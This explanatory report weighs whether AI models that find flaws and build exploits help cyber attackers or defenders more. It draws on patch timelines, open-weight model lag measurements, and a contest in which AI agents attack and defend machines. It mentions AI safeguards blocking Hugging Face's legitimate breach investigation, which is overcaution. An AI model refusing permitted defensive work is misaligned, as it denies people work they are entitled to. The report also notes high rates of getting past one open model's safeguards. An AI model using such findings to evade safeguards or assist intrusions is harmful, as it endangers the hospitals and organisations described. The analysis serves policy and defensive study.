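# When attackers and defenders share the same AI research tools: how to judge which side gains

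## What attackers and defenders each have to do

Software security is the work of keeping computer programs from doing things their owners forbid, such as handing patient records to a stranger. Most failures come from mistakes people make when writing the programs. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake that lets someone make a system do something forbidden. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm, and a patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. Attackers and defenders compete largely over who finds each flaw first and how long it stays unpatched afterwards.

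For most of the history of computing, finding flaws and building exploits took rare human skill. AI models can now do much of this work. Research automation is the use of AI models to carry out a research loop (search, hypothesis, test, revision) with little human help. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same loop can help a criminal break into a hospital's systems or help a programmer find and fix mistakes. Which of them gains more depends on what else each has to do.

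### The defender's steps

Suppose 10,000 hospitals, banks and town councils use a small company's program to open scanned documents. Eight years ago, one of the company's programmers made a mistake in the code that handles a rare file format, and nobody has noticed it yet. The mistake lets an attacker build a file that takes over any computer that opens it.

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US center that helps researchers and software makers deal with reported flaws, divides the defenders' work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Here a university researcher discovers the mistake and writes to the company. An engineer there checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others waiting. The company writes a patch, tests that it fixes the flaw without breaking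 anything else, and releases it with a public notice.

Before the release, an attacker can use the flaw as a zero-day, a vulnerability attacked before a fix is available. (Usage varies. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a program that gives defenders early access to strong models, applies the word to any flaw the software's developers did not know about, attacked or not.) After the release, the flaw is an N-day, meaning it is publicly known or fixed but still present on every system that lacks the fix, which at the moment of release is all 10,000.

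Each organization now has to work through its own steps. The hospital's technicians rank the patch against other patches, schedule it, download it, check that it is authentic, try it on a test machine, install it, restart the affected systems, and confirm that the change took effect. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes these steps and why organizations delay them. The hospital may be able to restart a machine only during a monthly maintenance outage, or may have to change other software first. In a highly regulated sector, the manufacturer may require long testing and certification, and a customer who installs the patch without waiting can lose the warranty. Delay can also be prudent, because a patch can halt operations or introduce a new vulnerability, but each day spent testing for these problems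 gives attackers another day. Meanwhile, the hospital can turn off the affected feature or isolate the machine, though this makes work less convenient.

Deployment latency and the patch gap are easy to confuse. Deployment latency is the time from the release of a fix to its installation on the affected systems. The patch gap is the time from when outsiders can first see the fix to when it reaches users. Suppose the company develops its program in public, so anyone can see the corrected code on March 1. It releases the finished patch on March 8, and the hospital installs it on April 12. The hospital's deployment latency is 35 days, and the patch gap is 42 days.

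The defenders in this example are a researcher, a company and 10,000 customers, and in CERT/CC's table of roles only the organization that runs the software can deploy the fix. If a model cuts the time needed to write the patch from a week to an hour, a hospital waiting for its maintenance window still can't install it any sooner. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of the race between attackers and defenders, also treats discovery and patching capacity as two separate bottlenecks.

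### The attacker's steps

An attacker can start in two ways. One is to search for an unknown flaw, as a defender does. When an attacker and a defender independently find the same flaw, it is called a rediscovery, or collision. The rate of collisions matters because fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents no attacks.

Attackers can also start from a patch, studying what it changed to find the flaw it fixes, and then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. NIST's *Creating a Program to Manage Security Patches and Vulnerabilities* warned in 2006 that attackers did this within days or even hours, which made the period just after a release especially dangerous. According to the same bulletin, most major attacks of the preceding few years had used flaws for which patches already existed.

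After finding a flaw, an attacker still has much to do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage sequence devised by the defense company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies possible targets (reconnaissance), turns the flaw into a usable weapon (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery) and sets it off (exploitation). The attacker then installs software that keeps the way in open (installation), controls the captured machine remotely (command and control), and carries out the intended theft, extortion or sabotage. With the invented flaw, an attacker might try 40 hospitals that still run the old version, break into three, and lock one hospital's records for ransom.

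Some of these stages used to take far more resources than others. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind identify finding vulnerabilities, building exploits and carrying out more sophisticated deception as the barriers that kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. Finding one zero-day could take an expert months. They argue that the main danger of AI here is that it could drastically reduce the resources needed, which would open the same attacks to many more people.

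Attackers have slow steps too. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that an intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a system that watches for odd behavior, and that a misstep at any of them can end the attack. Some intruders go slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms. But attackers don't need anyone to approve their work or assure the quality of their tools, and one who fails at 37 hospitals out of 40 may lose very little. Bengio and colleagues observe that defenders in critical sectors have trouble adopting AI tools because they lack standard ways to assure the tools' quality.

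Sorted by the kind of work involved, the two sequences look like this:

| Step | Kind of work | What a model can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Defender: find the flaw | Research | Nearly all of it |
| Defender: report and confirm it | Coordination, research | Confirming, more than agreeing on priorities |
| Defender: write the patch | Research | Nearly all of it |
| Defender: test the patch | Testing | Automatic tests; not certification or long trials |
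| Defender: release it | Coordination, permission | Drafting the notice |
| Defender: install it everywhere | Permission, testing, sometimes physical work | Scheduling and checking; not outage windows or site visits |
| Attacker: find the flaw or study the patch | Research | Nearly all of it |
| Attacker: build the exploit | Research | Nearly all of it |
| Attacker: pick targets | Research | Nearly all of it |
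| Attacker: break in and stay in | Research, under the eyes of the victim | Much of it, where stealth allows |
| Attacker: reach the goal | Varies | Sorting stolen data, more than collecting a ransom |

Research makes up most of an attacker's tasks and perhaps half of a defender's. Because of this difference, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert review for US policymakers, predicts that attackers will gain in the near term. AI speeds up reconnaissance and the discovery of flaws, but patching and response require coordination across teams and care to avoid unintended damage. The review adds that AI could make defense fundamentally stronger later on.

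The steps in the lower rows of the defender's list can change. If the document company ran the program on its own servers and customers used it over the internet, one installation would protect all 10,000 of them. The hospital has to wait because of how people chose to deliver the software, and changing that is possible but slow.

### What research automation adds to older tools

Automated tools have been used to search for software flaws for decades. The main method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing takes little effort, but random inputs seldom satisfy the long chain of conditions needed to trigger some flaws. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

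A model can do something closer to what a human researcher does. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a simulated computer, ordinary tools and the code of open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read), with no special instructions for finding flaws. On GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then reading the code directly, but neither approach worked. It then searched the history of past changes, found an old security fix, looked for other places where the same mistake might remain, and confirmed its guess by building a test file that crashed the program. In CGIF, which handles GIF images, the flaw came from assuming that compressed data is always smaller than the original. This is nearly always true, but seeing when it fails requires understanding the compression method, and tests that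 ran every line and every branch of the code could still have missed the flaw.

By February 2026 the team had confirmed more than 500 high-severity flaws in this way. Anthropic's researchers checked each of the first findings and wrote the patches by hand, and the company brought in outside researchers to help as the volume grew. The team had deliberately looked for memory corruption, which is fairly easy to confirm because it tends to cause a crash. Logic errors are harder to confirm because the program keeps running normally, so the 500 are weaker evidence about them.

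A model may not be equally good at attack and repair. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI systems on attacking and repairing the same 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws. An attack counted as successful if it reproduced the observable signs of an exploit, which is much less than a real attack requires. The system built on GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and the one built on Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 and 120. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at more repairs (175) than attacks (161), although that difference is small enough to be chance. The two GPT models ran with the same supporting software, so their results are directly comparable: GPT-5.5 managed 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. On five further pieces of software whose flaws were not public, repair scores were higher in two and attack scores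 in three.

A repair can also fail later. In 92 of 524 test intervals in the same study (about 18 percent), a different exploit worked after the defender had stopped the first one. Many of those intervals came from the same continuing sessions, and in some the defender was still working, so the 18 percent figure doesn't estimate how often finished patches fail. Still, the result is reason enough to count a flaw as closed only after someone has attacked the patch.

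### The question, and three meanings of "advantage"

Security people often argue that attackers have the advantage by citing the defender's dilemma, the claim that a defender must stop every attack while an attacker needs only one success. The National Academies call a version of this the basic asymmetry of the field. Lohn includes it among nine arguments from the literature that favor the attacker, and he also lists nine that favor the defender. One of those is nearly the reverse of the dilemma, that the attacker must get through all the defenses. Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole domain, and that the useful question is how AI shifts the current balance.

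So take a particular field, say hospital software in one country, and a particular period, since the answer for next year may differ from the answer for the next decade. Give attackers and defenders the same models at the same time. Does the expected harm rise or fall, compared with the same field and period without those models? In its simplest form the expected harm is

H = N × p × L

where N is the number of attacks attempted, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L the average loss when one does. Models can push each of these up or down.

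People who say that one side has "the advantage" may mean cost per success, the number of victims, or the total damage. Cost per success is close to the usual sense of the offense-defense balance, which compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. The three measures can move in different directions, as in the invented figures below, where attackers spend 5 million dollars in total in each row.

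| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Victims | Attacker's cost per success | Loss per victim | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the models | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $100,000 | $2 million | $100 million |
| Cheap attacks, quick recovery | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | $25,000 | $300,000 | $60 million |
| Few victims, but large ones | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $250,000 | $10 million | $200 million |

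In the middle row, each defense works better than before and the damage falls by 40 percent, even though four times as many organizations suffer a break-in. In the bottom row, attackers spend more on each success and reach fewer victims, yet the damage doubles, which could happen if the victims were suppliers that many hospitals depend on. A Lawfare article from a Columbia University project uses separate indicators for threat, vulnerability and consequence, which guards against treating a change in one as a change in the others.

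Total damage is the meaning that answers the question about harm. Cost per success still matters because it decides whom attackers bother with. A clinic that would pay a $50,000 ransom is safe from a profit-seeking criminal in the top row but a target in the middle one. This is why Slayton insists, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), on counting both the value of an operation and its cost to each side. Cost is also the hardest of the three to measure. Lohn mentions published cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude.

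An estimate for a given field then needs these quantities, in this order:

1. How soon, and how fully, each side can use the best models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, matter here because no company can withdraw them from an attacker.
2. The chance that one attempt succeeds, and the number of defenses it has to pass.
3. The speed-up each side gets on its own steps, and the step at which work then piles up.
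4. The number of flaws left to find, the rate at which new code adds more, and the rate of rediscovery.
5. The time from the report of a flaw to a patch.
6. The time from a visible fix to a working exploit.
7. The deployment latency, for the slowest institutions as well as the typical one.
8. The share of the system that defenders can cover by formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification.

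The same quantities apply outside software, under different names. In biology, the patch may be a vaccine, which is tested in people. Where attacks have already happened, analysts can check the estimate against their number and cost before using it to judge which side gains.

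## Check how equal the access is in practice

An estimate that assumes both sides have the same models at the same time needs correcting for who can actually use them. In 2026 the strongest models for security work were closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters private and everyone else uses the model through the developer's servers. The developer's staff can watch for misuse and ban users. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, 2026) thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models for this reason. Attackers can run open-weight models on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them.

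The first comparison is between the best closed model that defenders in the field can use and the best open-weight model. This comparison understates what some attackers have, since a government may build a strong model of its own or steal one.

### How many months open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the difference as a lag:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that did as well

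The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. If it does as well as a closed model from mid-February, the lag is four months.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used two kinds of test to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the most advanced models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. A technical person with little security experience could typically solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for an expert with more than ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

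The other kind is a simulated company network with weaknesses built in, where the model has to carry out a whole attack unaided. One of these networks has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to get through, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Nobody defends these networks and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the scores overstate how well every model would do against a defended network, though not obviously one model more than another.

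The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran its own tests of the same model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The research organization Epoch AI uses a third method, a cyber version of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results into one scale. Barry applied it to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

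| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
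| CAISI, security tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which fell further behind on the long attack. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, though a determined attacker would, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

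The table isn't evidence that the lag grew again between July and October, because Epoch AI tested a different model by a different method. Closed models had also improved unusually fast in the meantime. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its July figure couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat them.

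The lag between open-weight and closed models in general ability is a poor substitute for the lag measured on security tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the general lag at four months on average since January 2026, shorter than its figure for security. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found a shorter lag in security: the model matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in security.

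Measuring the gap in months also leaves out price. At advertised prices, AISI's full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $8,500 could buy about 100 runs with Opus, about 185 with GLM-5.2 or more than 7,000 with V4-Pro. The extra runs help only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, rather than stalling at the same step every time.

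### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

GLM-5.3 is the most important open-weight model for an estimate made in late 2026. Z.ai, which announced it in August, trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

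GLM-5.3 did less well at turning flaws into exploits. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own comparison of it with Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the security safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on a test called ExploitBench, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 therefore finished 58 percent as many tasks as Mythos 5 in two hours but only 53 percent as many in six, and that wider gap would matter to an attacker who can let the models run longer.

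Outside testers broadly agree with this picture. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite CAISI's September 17 assessment that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the firm's best result so far for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. A single success may be enough for an attacker, even though it falls short for a defender who wants a tool to work every time.

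Fasano and colleagues also found that simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The exact rate makes little difference to someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3's parameters, because they can remove the safeguards.

GLM-5.3 isn't the best open model at everything. Semgrep, which sells code-checking tools, tested how well models find flaws in source code. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of real flaws found with the share of alarms that were correct. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, GLM-5.3 scored 23.8 percent, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. The older GLM-5.2 scored 26.8 percent and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 36.9 percent. This ranking of the three Chinese models is nearly the opposite of their reputations.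 Evaluators should therefore test models on the task that matters in the field, with the software that the field uses.

### How long the head starts lasted

A closed model gives its authorized users a head start until attackers can get something similar. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has the best-documented one. It began on April 7, 2026, the day on which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, presented the model. If GLM-5.3 was the first open equivalent, as Fasano and colleagues suggest, the head start ended when Z.ai released the parameters in late August. That makes between four and five months, in which the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. (This counts flaws found, and fixing them is a separate matter.)

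Public records from the same spring support the same conclusion. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organizations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. It expected the counts to rise further, since flaws take a while to enter the records. The increase can't all be attributed to Glasswing, because other models were improving too. The browser maker Mozilla, one of the partners, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but found no entirely new classes of flaw with it. So at least in Mozilla's code, the head start let defenders do more of the kind of work that skilled people on either side could already do.

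OpenAI's program for defenders, Daybreak, should go into the estimate in the same way, as months of lead and flaws found. The length of the lead is easier to bound than the number of flaws. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI's security model GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks by June 23. In August, GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos 5 at building exploits. If those benchmarks are a fair guide to skill at building exploits, users of GPT-5.5-Cyber were at least two months ahead of anyone waiting for an open model.

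Even with GLM-5.3, selected security partners got a short head start. They used the model under controlled conditions for about two weeks before Z.ai released the parameters. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical. That total covers several models, so it doesn't measure how much the head start helped.

These leads can also overlap. By the time an open model had caught up with Mythos Preview, vetted organizations could already use Mythos 5. Defenders who move to each new closed model as it appears stay some months ahead for as long as open models lag behind. One-time access for a single project gives only a temporary advantage.

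### Why the same model can be worth more to one side

Even if the lag fell to zero, the two sides would get different results, because they would give the model different materials and use its answers for different purposes.

The document company from the earlier example has the source code, while an attacker may have only the finished program, which is harder to study. The company also has a test suite, a set of automatic checks that show what the program should do and whether a patch breaks anything. It can also scan each new version before release, so that customers never receive the flaws it catches and don't have to install patches for them. This helps a great deal with future code, but it does not help with the eight-year-old mistake in the software customers already use.

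Saxe thinks computing power favors defenders as a group, since they far outnumber attackers and have far more of the chips that run AI models. The advantage is less certain for any one defender, because a hospital can't use a bank's idle chips and an attacker can spend its whole budget on that hospital.

Attackers have other advantages. They can ignore a developer's terms of use, while a model's safeguards sometimes block defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards of leading US models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Attackers can also tolerate wrong leads. If nine of a model's ten leads are wrong, an attacker discards those nine and uses the tenth, but defending engineers have to check all ten. Attackers also choose their targets, so they can look for a program or institution where the model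 does well.

It's possible to measure some of this. Suppose the document company plants 100 known flaws in a private copy of its program and gives each model the same budget. It runs each model once with only the finished program, as an attacker would, and once with the source code and tests. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Flaws found, out of 100 | Finished program only | Source code and tests |
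|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 30 | 50 |
| Best closed model | 45 | 70 |

An attacker with the open model finds 30 flaws and the company with the closed model finds 70, so the company leads by 40. If the attacker also has the closed model, the lead shrinks to 25, so in this case the materials matter more than the model. For an open-source program, both sides' figures come from the right-hand column, and the lead disappears if they use the same model.

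The software around the model can matter as much as the model itself. The security firm Aisle claimed in June 2026 that its system was outperforming Anthropic's Mythos in several tests. A fair comparison therefore gives each side both the model and the tools it would really use.

### Whether defenders will adopt faster

Saxe argues that defenders stand to gain more from widely available models, and that the outcome depends on who uses the models, how, and how fast. Defenders have numbers and computing power, and they also control the software and networks under attack, which they can vet in advance. They are already losing, which gives them a strong motive to adopt new tools. A skilled, well-funded team of attackers has less to gain because it can already break into any organization it wants by traditional methods.

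As evidence, Saxe points out that AI that can help deceive people had been widely available for a few years without transforming how attackers work. Reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had mostly described AI improving existing tactics. But Saxe wrote this on July 1, 2026, almost two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so this evidence can't show what attackers would do with a model that builds complete exploits.

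The point about skilled teams also applies to only some attackers. In the formula H = N × p × L, the chance of success (p) can't rise much for a team that nearly always succeeds, but the number of attempts (N) can still rise if less skilled people can now attempt the same attacks. Saxe takes that possibility seriously in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, which describes criminals using private models to manage teams of hacking agents through the stages of a break-in with little human supervision.

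Critics doubt that defenders will move fast enough. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, an opponent of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who says that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. This is true once organizations have installed the system, but Papadatos doubts that they can do so quickly enough.

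Saxe's own list of what needs fixing partly supports the doubters. It includes administrator pages left exposed to the internet, logins without a second identity check, and old software with known flaws. Organizations had good reasons to fix all of these before AI, but many didn't, so motive alone is weak evidence that they will now adopt AI tools quickly.

The disagreement becomes easier to settle for a particular organization by adding adoption times to the lag:

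defender's lead = lag + attacker's adoption time − defender's adoption time

Suppose the lag is five months and a criminal group needs half a month to put a new open model to work. If the document company starts using each new closed model within a month, its lead is 5 + 0.5 − 1 = 4.5 months. If one of the hospitals needs a year to approve the same model, train its staff and connect it to its systems, its lead is 5 + 0.5 − 12 = −6.5 months, which means the criminals have the capability first. The company's early scanning can still protect the hospital from flaws in the document program if the hospital installs the patches, but it doesn't protect the hospital's own exposed administrator pages.

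## Test the claim that an attacker needs only one success

Criminals who get a new capability before a hospital does still have to break in. According to the defender's dilemma, they only have to keep trying until one attack works. That is true of only some attacks, depending on a few numbers, most of which AI can change.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea grew out of tests in which friendly experts, known as tiger teams, tried to break into US military computers. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), James P. Anderson told the Air Force that every known team had succeeded. Even if engineers fixed every flaw a team found, nobody could be sure that no others remained.

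Schell's *Computer Security* (1979) may contain the first full statement of the dilemma. Schell, an Air Force officer who had served on tiger teams, called the contest unbalanced because the designer has to find and patch every hole, while the enemy needs to find only one. New teams kept finding holes after earlier teams had found all they could. After Honeywell corrected the flaws that one team had reported in its Multics system, the team got in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Schell concluded that patching was a poor way to defend a system, not that defense was hopeless. Schell recommended that designers instead put all control over access into one small part of the system and prove that part correct.

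The best-known version of the claim is the IRA's. After its bomb failed to kill the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the group declared that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*. The computing version was called the defender's dilemma by December 2002. O'Reilly's contents list for *Writing Secure Code*, a programmers' guide by Howard and LeBlanc, includes a section on the dilemma with four principles: the attacker can choose the weakest point, look for unknown flaws, strike at any time and ignore the rules.

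Schell and the IRA both had in mind a very valuable target and irreversible harm. People now also apply the claim that an attacker needs only one success to criminals who would be happy to rob any one of a thousand hospitals, but a single success means something different in that case.

### One victim among many

Suppose an attacker tries n targets and has the same chance p of success at each, independently of the others. Each target holds out with chance 1 − p, so all of them hold out with chance (1 − p)^n, and

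chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A criminal group that tries 1,000 hospitals, with a one in 1,000 chance of success at each, has a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one. If the hospitals improve their security and cut the chance at each to one in 10,000, the group's overall chance falls to 9.5 percent. If the group then uses cheap AI agents to try 10,000 targets, its overall chance returns to 63 percent. Lohn points out that defenders have to lower the chance of success in each attempt as fast as attackers raise the number of attempts, just to keep the rate of intrusion where it was.

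So the claim holds for this group, because it will take any victim. But 63 percent is its chance of at least one success. On average, it succeeds against only one of the original 1,000 hospitals (n × p). Expected harm depends on that average, because H = N × p × L counts every attempt and every loss.

The chance of at least one success is the better guide when a single success would be catastrophic. Schell worried that an enemy could redirect nuclear missiles by getting into the computers that aim them. In cases like that, it matters little that the attack failed on the other 999 systems.

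The formula also holds only if the targets are independent, and they often aren't. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same program to open scanned documents, one exploit might work on all of them. Suppose the criminals have one chance in a thousand of finding such an exploit. Their chance of at least one success drops from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, but a success now means 1,000 victims, so the average number of victims is still one. An estimate therefore needs both p and a list of the software that the targets share.

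### Many ways into one system

The same arithmetic applies to a single target with many flaws. The computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, worked through an example in 2001. A large program has a million flaws, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An IRA member who wants the British Army's list of informers can spare 1,000 hours a year, and finds about one flaw in that time. The army gets the benefit of ten million hours of testing a year. By Anderson's count it finds 100,000 flaws, yet there is only a 10 percent chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. (The stated hours actually give about 10,000 flaws and 1 percent, which is worse for the army.)

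Anderson considered three ways around this problem. First, perhaps only one flaw in a hundred matters for security, but the attacker would then need only 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than the army's. Second, a single change might remove a whole class of flaws. For example, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) could block a common memory error. Third, designers could make the critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its flaws, much as Schell had proposed. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make work harder for the developers they wanted to attract.

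Lohn imagines a strong defensive model that closes a million ways into a system and a weaker attacking model that tries a thousand. If both models find flaws at random from a large pool, the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. The example depends on that randomness, because none of the attacker's attempts will work if the stronger model finds every flaw the weaker one finds.

If a defender has closed 99.9 percent of the ways in and an attacker finds a thousand of them at random, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is still open. If the defender has already found all thousand, the chance is zero. Two sides with the same model may well find many of the same flaws, which would put real cases between these two. Rohlf (2024) argues in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma* that AI could shift the old asymmetry in defenders' favor, provided they adopt it.

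### A chosen target

The claim is weakest when an attacker targets one particular hospital and must complete several steps to reach its records. If there are five steps and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33 percent of the time (0.8^5). It succeeds 59 percent of the time if each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 3 percent if each succeeds 50 percent of the time. Adding a sixth step at 80 percent lowers the 33 percent to 26 percent.

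Defenders have their own version of this slogan, with the roles reversed. TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) argues that the defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding. According to slides from the software company Splunk (2022), the dilemma is the attacker's because the attacker has to evade detection at every phase.

The defenders' slogan is also overstated. A sign of intrusion helps only if somebody sees it, understands it and acts before the attacker finishes. Lohn notes that networks produce so many records that defenders usually discard some to keep the volume manageable. Some attacks also take very few steps. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let attackers take other users' private information straight from websites, because those websites were built to answer strangers and had few other defenses. Groš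 (2021) argues that attackers have the upper hand, but that they also work under uncertainty and have no absolute advantage.

### What cheap retries and cheap monitoring change

The 33 percent figure gives the attacker one try at each step. AI makes further tries cheap, so it matters what happens when a try fails. Suppose each try succeeds with chance s and the defender notices it and throws the attacker out with chance d. Otherwise it fails without anyone noticing, and the attacker tries again. With unlimited tries, the chance of getting through one step is

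s / (s + d)

and the chance of getting through five steps is that number to the fifth power. Some invented figures show how much this matters:

| Case | Try succeeds | Defender notices | Try fails unnoticed | Chance of passing all five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring, one try per step | 80% | 5% | 15% | 33% |
| Weak monitoring, unlimited tries | 80% | 5% | 15% | 74% |
| Strong monitoring, unlimited tries | 60% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
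| Strong monitoring, stealthier attacker | 80% | 10% | 10% | 55% |

Easier retries more than double the attacker's chance of success when monitoring is weak, but easier monitoring can cancel that entire increase. If the attacker's models also become more skillful and harder to detect, the chance rises again, to 55 percent. Which row describes a hospital depends largely on whether a person or an AI is watching its network overnight. Large companies already have staff on duty around the clock, but most small ones don't, so small companies have the most to gain from a model that can reliably investigate alarms by itself.

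Attackers can avoid some of this monitoring by rehearsing elsewhere. Schell noted in 1979 that they could perfect an attack on a similar computer of their own before touching the target. With a model, an attacker can fail thousands of times there without the defender noticing. Monitoring helps only with steps that have to happen on the victim's network, such as moving from one machine to the next.

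An attacker can also repeat the whole campaign. With a 33 percent chance each time, three independent campaigns have a 70 percent chance of at least one success, so the original dilemma returns even for a chosen target. But the defender can learn from failed campaigns. If each failure reveals enough to halve the next campaign's chance, the chance of at least one success in three campaigns is 48 percent, and it stays below 53 percent however many more follow. The attacker's best plan is then to avoid being recognized, which limits how freely it can retry.

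### The same model on both sides

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend the same machines at the same time in a capture-the-flag contest, where teams break into practice computers to reach hidden files called flags. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical Linux machines with flaws built in. Each team ran two Claude Sonnet 4 agents, one to protect its own machine and one to attack the opponent's.

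The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent got only its target's network address. A match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its machine's services stopped working. Two teams in 23 matches made 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense:

| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker captured the flag of an ordinary user | 6 | 13.0% |
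| Attacker captured the administrator's flag | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defender found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

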